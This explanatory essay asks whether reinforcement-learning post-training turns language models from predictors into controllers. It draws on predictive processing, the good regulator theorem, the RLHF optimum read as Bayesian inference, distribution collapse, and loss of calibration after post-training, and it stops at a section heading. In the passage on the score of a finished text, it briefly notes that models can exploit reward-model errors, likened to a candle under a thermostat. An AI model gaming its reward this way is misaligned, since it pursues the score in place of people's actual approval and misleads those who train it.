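# Whether reinforcement-learning post-training turns language-model predictors into controllers

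## Two jobs a prediction can do, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network to predict a very large body of existing text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. In this phase, developers train the model to imitate good answers and to produce outputs that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score (the reward) and becomes more likely to produce outputs that scored well. Chat assistants, reasoning models and software agents have all been through post-training.

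A base model predicts text, but how post-training changes the role of those predictions is an open question. Post-training might only give the model something new to predict, such as what a helpful assistant would write. Or it might give the model internal states that steer a conversation, a proof or a piece of software toward some result.

A weather forecaster who predicts sun and then sees rain changes the forecast. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 16 keeps its setting and turns on the heating until the room reaches 20. In both cases a measurement differs from a value, but the thermostat removes the difference by changing the room rather than the value. An engineer would call the thermostat's 20 degrees a set-point. One influential theory of the brain treats set-points as a special kind of prediction, odd as that sounds, and the question about language models borrows its terms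 from that theory.

### Finding out and keeping steady

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, works within predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain perceives by guessing. The brain has no direct access to whatever causes its sensory signals, so it predicts the signals, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the mismatch (the prediction error) to improve the next guess. It can also get rid of the error by acting so that the signals change, which theorists call active inference. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, apply this idea to ordinary movement. In their account, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that has already moved, and reflexes in the spinal cord make the prediction come true. The brain has to give less weight to signals from the still arm, because otherwise they would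 correct the prediction and the arm would not move.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth distinguishes two kinds of inference by their purpose. Epistemic inference works out the most likely causes of sensory signals, so a prediction's job is to match what is or will be the case. Instrumental inference puts control ahead of discovery, and in it "prior beliefs can serve as targets or set points", so a prediction's job is to help bring about or maintain an outcome.

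Epistemic prediction can involve action, just as control-oriented prediction does. Someone who turns a coffee cup around to see whether it has a handle is acting in order to find out, and Seth and Friston give eye movements as another example. The two kinds of prediction differ in what the action does to the error. Turning the cup gathers evidence that may change the prediction, whereas heating the room removes the mismatch without changing the prediction of 20 degrees.

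Catching a ball takes control but very little finding out. Seth describes it in *We Are Beast Machines* (Nautilus, 2021), adapted from his book *Being You*. Expert cricket fielders keep moving so that their angle of gaze to the ball rises at a steadily decreasing rate, and if they manage this they will intercept it. They are holding an appearance constant, so they don't need to calculate where the ball will land or have an accurate belief about it.

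Seth introduced the distinction in *Inference to the Best Prediction*, a 2015 reply to the philosopher Wanja Wiese. He proposed a continuum between the two, with active inference leaning sometimes toward control and sometimes toward revealing causes. He also argued that the best predictions for a controller are the ones that let it keep things steady under many different disturbances, and these need not be the most accurate.

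These ideas come from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and apparently purposeful machines. In *The predictive brain and its cybernetic origins*, part of a longer 2015 essay, Seth traces them to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby started from the essential variable, a quantity such as blood sugar or body temperature that must stay within limits for the organism to survive. He built a machine, the homeostat, with two layers of feedback. The first layer kept its variables within bounds, much as a thermostat does. When that failed, the second layer changed the machine's own settings at random, without forecasting the effects, until the machine became stable again.

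Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that good control requires a model. They take a system with states S, a regulator with actions R, and outcomes Z that the two produce together. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible (formally, when the entropy H(Z) is at its minimum). If a regulator's actions in the same state of the system sometimes lead to different outcomes, shifting probability toward the more common outcome would reduce the variation, so the regulator is not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of those actions for each state makes the regulator's behaviour a mapping from S to R, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

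That result is weaker than the title suggests. By their own account, it covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and more complicated ones may do equally well without being models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They show that whenever an agent keeps itself and its surroundings within some good set of states, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that it updates from its sensors. The theorem covers a thermostat keeping a room between 19 and 25 degrees and an organism regulating its own temperature. But the observer supplies the good set and the beliefs, and the model may be trivial. Successful control alone is therefore weak evidence that a predictive state inside the system is doing the controlling. To test this in a language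 model, researchers have to examine its internal states and intervene on them.

Seth applies control-oriented prediction mainly to the inside of the body. In *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and predictive selfhood*, from the same 2015 essay, he explains that an unexpected sight may be harmless or even useful, whereas an unexpected level of blood oxygen is likely to be bad. He notes in the section on *Active inference* that an organism also gains little by driving its essential variables to their limits to check that they come back. His example is a fall in blood sugar. Prediction errors first update the brain's expectations, which the person feels as hunger. Hunger conflicts with a higher-level expectation of a stable body, and that larger error can go away if the body breaks down fat or the person finds something to eat.

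Seth extends this account to emotion and the self. He holds that moods and emotions are perceptions shaped by how well the body is being regulated. *Being a beast machine* (2018), which he wrote with Manos Tsakiris, describes the basic sense of being a body as instrumental inference about the body's interior. He also ties this to the way living things continually produce themselves. It remains uncertain how much of this is true of brains, and Seth and Friston conceded in 2016 that direct evidence for or against such bodily predictions was still lacking. *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) also objects on conceptual grounds that the body regulates itself in anticipation even during dreamless sleep, so control-oriented prediction alone cannot distinguish felt selfhood. One can still use the distinction between finding out and controlling without accepting the theory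 of consciousness that Seth builds on it.

### Consulting a prediction and fulfilling one

"Control-oriented" still covers two arrangements, and much of the evidence about language models depends on keeping them apart.

The cow in Conant and Ashby's paper has both a set-point and a forecast. The set-point is the steady temperature at which it holds its blood. If the blood cools, a centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. But when a stream of ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the nervous system senses the cold at the skin and reacts before any error occurs. The signal from the skin works as a forecast that the cow uses to keep its blood at the set-point. A wrong forecast needs correcting, while blood that is colder than the set-point needs warming.

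A value estimate is a consulted prediction too. A chess player looks at a position, feels that she is probably losing, and picks a riskier move. Her estimate serves control by guiding her choice, but it is correct only if she really is losing, and it should rise if her opponent blunders. A world model, a set of predictions about what would follow from each available action, also serves control and is correct only if its predictions are true. Seth's 2015 essay describes a four-legged robot, built by Josh Bongard and colleagues, that started with no knowledge of its own shape. It generated candidate models of its body, tried the movements for which the best models made different predictions, kept the models that predicted its sensations well, and used the result to work out how to walk. When the experimenters removed a leg, the robot's predictions failed and it repeated the process to revise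 its model.

When a prediction is used as a set-point, the system instead keeps the prediction and acts until it comes true. This is what Seth means by prior beliefs serving as targets.

The contrast can also be stated mathematically. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), by Beren Millidge and colleagues, compares two ways of building an agent. Suppose an agent wants to arrive at work dry when rain is likely. In control as inference, the agent keeps an accurate model of what will happen, including the rain, and adds a separate variable for success. It assumes that this variable is true and infers which actions would make it true, such as taking an umbrella. In active inference, the agent has no separate variable. It biases the model itself towards predicting that it will arrive dry, then picks the actions that make this prediction most likely to come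 true. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), describes the first agent with two quantities: p(o|x), the unbiased probability of observations o given the state of the world x, and p(Ω|x,a), the probability of success Ω given that state and an action a. The second agent has only a biased distribution over observations, p̃(o), which combines what is likely with what the agent wants.

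Both agents take the umbrella, so behaviour alone may not be enough to tell them apart. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) treats the difference between them as a choice of how to implement one more general scheme. If the agents differ anywhere, it is probably in what they expect. The agent with the biased model presumably overestimates its chance of staying dry, while the agent with the accurate model knows that it may well get wet. A language model trained with rewards could resemble either agent, or it could resemble neither and simply have good habits.

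### Pretraining, where the world cannot give way

In pretraining the model reads a fixed body of text and, at each position, gives a probability to the token that really came next. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here π is the model and yⱼ is the token at position j. The loss on the true next token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss.

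In pretraining, the text already exists, and the model's outputs cannot change it. If the model predicts "Paris" and the next word is "Lyon", it can reduce the error only by changing its prediction. This kind of training could never produce a thermostat, because it gives the model nothing like heating to switch on. The pretraining loss is therefore about as purely epistemic as a training signal could be.

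To generate text, a program samples a token from the model's prediction, adds it to the input and runs the model again, so each prediction helps create the text it was about. In this limited sense even a base model fulfils its own predictions, but it did not learn to do so to bring about any particular result, because pretraining never scored it on the consequences of its own text.

The pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that a base model is best thought of as a simulator, comparable to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text as simulacra, comparable to the things those laws govern. On this view, a character may scheme or plead, but the simulator favours no outcome and continues the text in whatever way is likely. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a related view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They considered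 a chatbot playing twenty questions that claims to have thought of an object but need not have settled on one. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that is equally consistent with everything said so far.

The simulator view is an interpretation and could be wrong about particular models. Even so, a base model that continues a story about a determined general will write goal-directed sentences without any reinforcement learning. Purposeful text from a post-trained model is therefore weak evidence that post-training gave the model a purpose.

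### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect good answers to typical requests and train the model on them with the same next-token loss as before, changing only the text. The model moves from predicting internet text in general toward predicting text by the writers of those answers, and it still has no influence on what they wrote.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafail Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Its loss is

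−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the new model back. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the frozen copy, and lowers that of the rejected one. In the standard form the pairs exist before training starts. The method is thus off-policy: the model learns which of two texts people liked, and never finds out what happens when it writes something itself.

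*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score, usually minus a KL penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The reward model serves as the environment, but it is also an epistemic predictor, since it is trained to match human judgments.

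The model now learns from text it produced, so changing the model changes what it learns from next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "inherently circular" for this reason, and describes reinforcement learning as the basis of modern reasoning models. Developers mostly train those models with verifiable rewards, which are computed by checking a result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or whether a program passes its tests. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) writes such a reward as a function r(x, y) that equals 1 if answer y to problem x is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training maximises the average of r over the model's own answers.

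One method in that paper, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), requires little change to the training procedure. It has the model answer many problems, discards every answer that earned 0, and trains the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. It then repeats the cycle with the new model. The loss is the same as in ordinary prediction training, but the model wrote the text it trains on, and STaR selected that text by the reward it earned.

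Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model reason before guessing the next token of an ordinary text, and reward it when the guess is right. The final guess remains epistemic, because the model cannot alter the text it is guessing. The reasoning before the guess is a more interesting case, since training favours whatever reasoning leads to a correct guess. Whether a model trained by reinforcement learning is aimed at changing the world therefore depends on what the reward measured and what the model's outputs could affect.

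Agentic training with tools widens what a model can affect. The model can run code, search the web or edit files, and the results are added to its input before it continues. When a model only writes text, the token it chooses fully determines the next state. A tool, however, can return an error message, an empty page or a changed file, so something the model did not write can go wrong partway through, and the model can respond to it. This is the first stage at which training regularly involves compensating for disturbances, as any controller must.

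Even so, the reward does not determine whether the model becomes a controller, meaning a system that selects outputs by their effect on some variable and compensates when something disturbs that variable. Reinforcement learning is a feedback loop that selects outputs by their effects, but the finished model may not do the same when someone uses it. It could instead have learned a large stock of responses that worked during training, and go on producing them even after they stop working. Distinguishing a controller from a stock of learned responses requires evidence about the particular model.

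### Four questions to put to each case

1. *What is the state about?* It might concern the next token, the chance that an answer is right, the reaction of a user, or the energy a system has left. Researchers often look for such a state with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity off the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues is a reason not to stop at that, since an observer can find beliefs in any good regulator.

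2. *Does altering it change the outcome?* A thermometer that hangs on the wall with no wire to the boiler tracks the temperature perfectly and controls nothing. In a neural network an experimenter can overwrite the state and watch what the model does. If behaviour stays the same, the state was probably a bystander. If behaviour changes, the state has some part in producing it, though it may still be either a value estimate or a set-point.

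3. *When the state and the outcome disagree, which of them gives way?* This is the thermostat question, and it needs an experiment that forces a disagreement. A value estimate should drop when the work goes badly. A set-point should stay put while the model's outputs change until the gap closes. Bodies complicate the picture, because they move their own set-points: blood pressure rises for a moment when a person stands up, which prevents fainting. So a set-point need not be fixed for ever. It has to hold for long enough that action, and not revision, removes the error.

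4. *Is the effect absent before reinforcement learning?* Answering this takes a comparison with the base model, and preferably also with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning or DPO. If the base model already shows the effect, pretraining produced it. If the effect appears after supervised fine-tuning, imitation was enough. Only an effect that arrives with reinforcement learning, and does not come from the same amount of training on other people's text, can count as that method's doing.

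## Training on human preferences: a new policy or an updated prediction?

InstructGPT, a set of assistants that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3, is an early, fully documented case of RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe hiring about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. Supervised fine-tuning then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced a first assistant.

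The contractors then ranked answers that models had written, between four and nine for each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number r. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

so a difference between two scores is a forecast. It gives the log odds that a contractor will prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means a 73 per cent chance. In a check on held-out people, reward models picked the preferred answer about 72 per cent of the time for contractors whose judgments they had learned from, and about 70 per cent for others. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so much of the remaining error is probably disagreement among people.

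Reinforcement learning came last. The model received a prompt, wrote one answer and got one score, and the episode ended there. Over 256,000 episodes, training pushed up

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where E is the average over the model's own answers. KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The reference π₀ was the assistant that had learned by imitation, not the raw base model, and β was 0.02. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a model that chases the score too hard finds answers that the reward model overrates. (Their preferred variant also trained on pretraining text during this step. The algebra below describes the plain version.)

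Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, so a good prompt alone produced part of the improvement. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only by imitation about 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning evidently changed the answers, but we can't tell from a preference rate whether the model had acquired an aim or a better idea of what good answers look like.

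### The distribution that training aims at

The objective has an exact solution, and most of the argument about RLHF turns on its form. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The values in square brackets need not add up to 1, so call their sum Z and divide by it:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

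Substituting π\* into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

Training π cannot change the first term. The second term is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π equals π\*. The optimal policy is therefore π\*, which we get by multiplying each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescaling the probabilities so they sum to one.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. At β = 0.5, the factor for B is e², or about 7.39. The weights are then 0.7 for A and 2.22 for B, which gives B a probability of 0.76. The resulting model has an average reward of 0.76 and a penalty of 0.22, for a net of 0.54. A model that always answered B would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.60, for a net of 0.40. The starting model has an average reward of 0.30 and no penalty.

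| β | Weight of A | Weight of B | Trained probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.22 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | about 6,600 | above 0.999 |
| 0 (no penalty) | – | – | 1 |

Without the penalty, any probability left on A lowers the average reward, so the optimum puts all the probability on B. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Under this objective, a model that could write a thousand decent poems on request should write the single highest-scoring one every time. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training sampled every possible text, the optimum would still be one text, or a few tied ones. Korbak and colleagues list earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation where models trained for reward lost fluency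 and variety in this way.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, the optimum gives every output some probability if the reference does. That probability can be very small, however. At β = 0.1, answer A survives with a probability of about one in ten thousand. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps falling without a penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that collapse remains common in practice and attributes it to the direction of the divergence. KL(π‖π\*) averages over what the trained model already writes, so it barely penalizes the model for neglecting a good answer that it never produces.

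### Reward as evidence

The formula for π\* has the shape of Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times the likelihood of some evidence gives, after rescaling, a posterior. Korbak and colleagues take the resemblance literally. They introduce a variable O that equals 1 when a text is good, shift the rewards so that none is above zero, and define the probability of O = 1 given text y as exp(r(y)/β). Bayes' rule then gives

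p(y | O = 1) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / p(O = 1)

which is π\* again, with p(O = 1) in the place of Z. The starting model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

In the example, subtracting 1 from both rewards leaves the optimum unchanged. At β = 0.5, B then counts as good with probability 1 and A with probability about 0.14. Given that a text drawn from the starting model is good, the probability that it is B is 0.76. In Korbak and colleagues' illustration, r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and the trained model's ideal distribution is the starting model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

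Someone could also produce this distribution without further training by drawing 1,000 answers from the starting model, keeping all 300 Bs, and keeping each A with probability 0.14. About 95 As would remain, so 76 per cent of the remaining answers would be B. Korbak and colleagues treat such filtering as another way to sample from the posterior, and RLHF as a way to build an approximation of the posterior into the model's weights.

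They also compare RLHF with other methods. Reward maximisation without a divergence term leads to collapse, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs about as well as RLHF. They conclude that closeness to a target distribution explains RLHF's success and that reward maximisation does not. This seems right about fluency and variety, but training still needs the reward to change the model's behaviour. If every answer had the same score, the optimum would be π₀ and nothing would change.

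Better support for the predictive reading comes from evidence that a model can learn to write preferred text by prediction alone, with no reward to maximise. Korbak's (2024) thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes pretraining a model to predict the next token of internet text, given a score for how well each piece of text matched human preferences. Of the pretraining objectives Korbak compared, this one gave the best alignment with those preferences.

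*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that a model tuned with RLHF is well described as a predictive model with a condition applied, rather than as some sort of agent. It rates the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. The derivation above does not settle the question, because it describes the optimum of an objective and the hypothesis is about the trained network. Training may stop well short of the optimum or reach it by an unexpected route.

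The result of reinforcement learning can differ greatly from the Bayesian update, because it depends on a search that the formula for π\* leaves out. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe training with verifiable rewards as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution, which fits the Bayesian picture. In one experiment, they rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time learned to do so after a plateau of 40 steps, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned. Bayes' rule has no such threshold. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, it would raise 0.5 per cent to 99 per cent. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model happens to write, and a rare success may come too seldom to matter. When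 Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, models learned behaviour that they had almost never shown before.

### The same mathematics describes controllers

Even if a tuned model matched π\* exactly, that would not show that it is still a predictor with updated beliefs, because the same derivation works for systems that anyone would call controllers.

Korbak and colleagues took their derivation from control as inference, which Levine sets out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) for an agent that moves through states s by taking actions a. Each step has a variable O, which equals 1 with probability exp(r(s,a)). The agent sets every O to 1 and computes a posterior over its actions. If each action has only one possible result, the probability of a whole course of action is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the most probable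 course is the one an ordinary planner would choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the procedure as "computation, not statistical inference". This seems right, because the agent assumes success in order to work out what to do, without having found evidence that it will succeed.

Active inference applies the same idea to physical tasks. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) treats rewards as prior probabilities over observations, so a desirable outcome is one to which the agent's model assigns a high probability. The agent picks actions that bring the future it expects close to the future it prefers, and it also favors actions that teach it something. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car must climb a hill and is rewarded only at the goal, the agent performed optimally after a single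 trial. It also learned to make a simulated animal body run and flip. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise builds the preferred future into its model and uses no explicit reward function.

The equivalence that Korbak and colleagues prove between maximizing reward and matching a target distribution cannot settle whether RLHF leaves a language model a predictor or makes it a controller. An engineer can write the objective for a car that drives itself up a hill in either form, and the car is under control in both cases. If the equivalence showed that RLHF leaves a mere predictor, it would show that the car is a mere predictor too.

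The tuned model resembles the active-inference agent that Millidge and colleagues describe, whose goals bias its predictions. The distribution π\* combines what was likely with what people prefer, and the unbiased π₀ is not used after training. But the active-inference agent predicts its observations, and it has to act on the world before those predictions come true. A language model predicts its own next words, and sampling a word fulfils the prediction immediately. The predicted answer and the given answer therefore cannot differ, so there is no mismatch for action to correct. To test whether the prediction changes to fit the answer or the reverse, an experimenter needs a state inside the network that could fail to match the eventual answer.

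### What the evidence is evidence of

The Bayesian reading relies heavily on the word "evidence", which is open to challenge here. Ordinary evidence bears on a fact, and a posterior can be mistaken about that fact. If the starting model gives B a probability of 0.3 and B follows such prompts half the time in ordinary text, then 0.3 is wrong. It is much harder to say what would make 0.76 wrong. The developers chose β, and if they had set it to 2, the same model and human judgments would have produced 0.41.

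InstructGPT set β to 0.02, so the formula multiplies every difference in score by fifty. If two answers' scores differ by 0.1, contractors should prefer the higher-scoring one about 52.5 per cent of the time, but the target distribution shifts the odds toward that answer by a factor of about 148. Under the ordinary rules of evidence, so large an update would require fifty independent judgments, each as strong as the forecast, and the developers had only one forecast. Probabilities adjusted in this way are a poor record of how often anything is the case, and RLHF can damage a model's calibration.

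A defender of the predictive reading can answer that forecasts can be conditional. "If it stays dry on Saturday, how many people will come?" has a true answer even if it rains. "What would this reply be like if readers approved of it?" is a similar question, which the contractors' rankings help to answer. Lowering β changes the supposed approval from mild to nearly unanimous. On this view, the tuned model predicts well-received answers and isn't trying to please, just as a base model continuing a war story isn't trying to win the war. The best argument for this view is that the filter produces the tuned distribution without changing the starting model, so that distribution alone is not a sign that the network has acquired an aim.

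Someone who thinks that RLHF makes controllers can use the filter to support their view. The starting model may be only a predictor, but the starting model and the filter together select outputs by their effect on a score. That selection remains when it is trained into the weights. It also requires something like foresight from the model, because the model writes from left to right and the score comes at the end.

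Suppose the starting model opens with "Certainly" or "Perhaps" equally often. Each answer scores either 1 or 0, and answers score 1 nine times out of ten after "Certainly" but one time out of ten after "Perhaps". At β = 0.5, the weight of "Certainly" is 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1, or 6.75, and the weight of "Perhaps" is 1.64. The ideal trained model therefore opens with "Certainly" 80 per cent of the time, even though no one scored the opening itself. Levine shows that such adjustments are a soft version of the value functions in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the ideal probability of the next word includes an estimate of how well the answer will go.

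But a perfect predictor of approved answers would make the same adjustment. Anyone told that an answer had been well received would think it more likely to have begun with "Certainly". The two sides agree on the probabilities that an ideal model should output, but disagree about whether the network produces them by estimating success as it writes or by having learned which openings good answers tend to have. Settling this requires evidence from inside the network. The predictive side has shown that RLHF *need not* create a controller, but hasn't shown that it doesn't.

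### A score on one finished text

Whatever the network does internally, part of the InstructGPT procedure behaves like a controller whose controlled variable is the reward model's score. Training changes the model's answers to raise that score. The developers could also collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the process, which corrects some of the errors that build up. But this feedback loop runs through weight updates and engineers' decisions. After training, the model answers users without receiving a score.

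The score is also distinct from people's approval, and where the two differ, training optimises the score. Korbak and colleagues note that models can exploit mistakes in a reward model, much as holding a candle under a thermostat's sensor could shut off the heating in a cold room.

The procedure includes a value estimate during training. A separate network that began as a copy of the reward model estimated the expected score of an answer, and the training algorithm used those estimates to determine which choices had helped. The assistant doesn't use this network when it writes answers. It may develop its own value estimate, but the objective doesn't require one that a researcher could identify.

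During this training, the environment mostly does not respond to what the model writes. Each word joins the text, no user interrupts, and the score arrives after the last word. Clay and colleagues compare text generation with a single reward at the end to a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and collects one reward. Inference and control are also hardest to tell apart in this setting, as Levine's treatment of chance shows.

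Suppose an agent must choose between an option that always pays −1 and a coin toss that pays 0 on heads or −10 on tails. The toss pays −5 on average, so a sensible controller takes the sure loss. Inferring the choice from assumed success can give a different answer. The sure loss has a "success" probability of e⁻¹, or 0.37, while the toss has one of about 0.50, because heads counts as complete success and tails as almost none. Conditioning on success therefore favours the toss, as though the agent could arrange for heads. Levine restores the sensible answer by holding the behaviour of the world fixed and letting only the agent's choices vary. In an uncertain world, inference and control coincide only with this restriction. It makes no difference in InstructGPT's training, because nothing outside the model is uncertain while it writes.

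One small exception is that RLHF could in principle have taught the model to compensate for its own mistakes. During training the model sampled its words at random from its own distribution, so it must sometimes have picked a bad one, and an answer that recovered would have scored better than one that did not. To test this, an experimenter could insert a wrong sentence into a half-written answer and compare how the imitation-only model and the RLHF model continue. Ouyang and colleagues' preference tests compared finished answers, which a controller and a model with a large repertoire of learned responses could produce equally well.

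## What happens to a model's confidence

A language model that answers questions is well calibrated if about 30 per cent of the answers to which it gives a 30 per cent probability are right, about 80 per cent of those to which it gives 80 per cent are right, and so on. Probabilities meant to match the facts should be calibrated, so a change in calibration during post-training is a clue that their function has changed.

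The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90 per cent confident in 50 of its answers, of which 35 (70 per cent) are right, and 60 per cent confident in the other 50, of which 30 (60 per cent) are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model were 65 per cent confident in every one of these answers, its ECE would be zero.

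### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probability that each version of the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The questions came from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between probability and accuracy, was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model, about ten times as large. Post-training probably did not remove much knowledge, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of exams.

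*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason why base models are well calibrated. If scaling a model's high probabilities up or down would reduce the pretraining loss, further training should make that correction. For example, if a text can continue in two ways and the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the one that occurs 60 per cent of the time, its average loss is 0.78. The loss would fall to 0.67 if the model gave that continuation 0.6 instead.

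A reward for right answers instead favours always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose that for some type of question answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and the model cannot distinguish the cases. If it answers A with probability p, its average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p). Matching the true frequencies gives an average reward of 0.52, while always answering A gives 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of A toward 1, although A is still right only 60 per cent of the time. A KL penalty weakens this effect, but with β at 0.1 and a calibrated starting model, the formula for the RLHF optimum still gives A a probability of 0.92.

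After reward training, the probability a model assigns to an answer measures how readily the model will give that answer, and no longer how often it would occur in text. A high probability therefore need not mean that the model is certain. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a drug is the better choice for 60 per cent of patients, and can't tell which ones, should prescribe it to all of them, even though she isn't certain it will work. The probability is still not a set-point, because the model does nothing to make the answer right.

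OpenAI's comparison has no intermediate versions, so it does not show which stage of post-training worsened calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from one lineage, built on the open model Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes this to DPO's loss not being proper. A loss is proper if a model minimises it on average by giving the true probabilities, as is the case for the next-token loss. Since DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, a model can lose its calibration without any on-policy reinforcement learning.

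The chat format may also affect a model's confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. Who wrote an answer does not affect whether it is right, so it is hard to interpret the models' confidence as purely an estimate of correctness.

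However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, had a lower ECE than their base versions under all three methods used to extract confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) treats Qwen3's calibration as degraded by reinforcement learning, and reports that supervised fine-tuning brought the ECE of a small Qwen3 model down to 0.034. More reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose. For example, if a model is always 95 per cent confident, better answers alone will lower its ECE.

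That may explain part of the disagreement but can't explain all of it, because *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation* also found that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better after post-training. So the damage in GPT-4 looks like a common but not inevitable result of post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* still described it as the normal result in September 2026, though the small model in *Know When You're Wrong* is weak evidence about that year's largest systems.

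### Grading that rewards a guess

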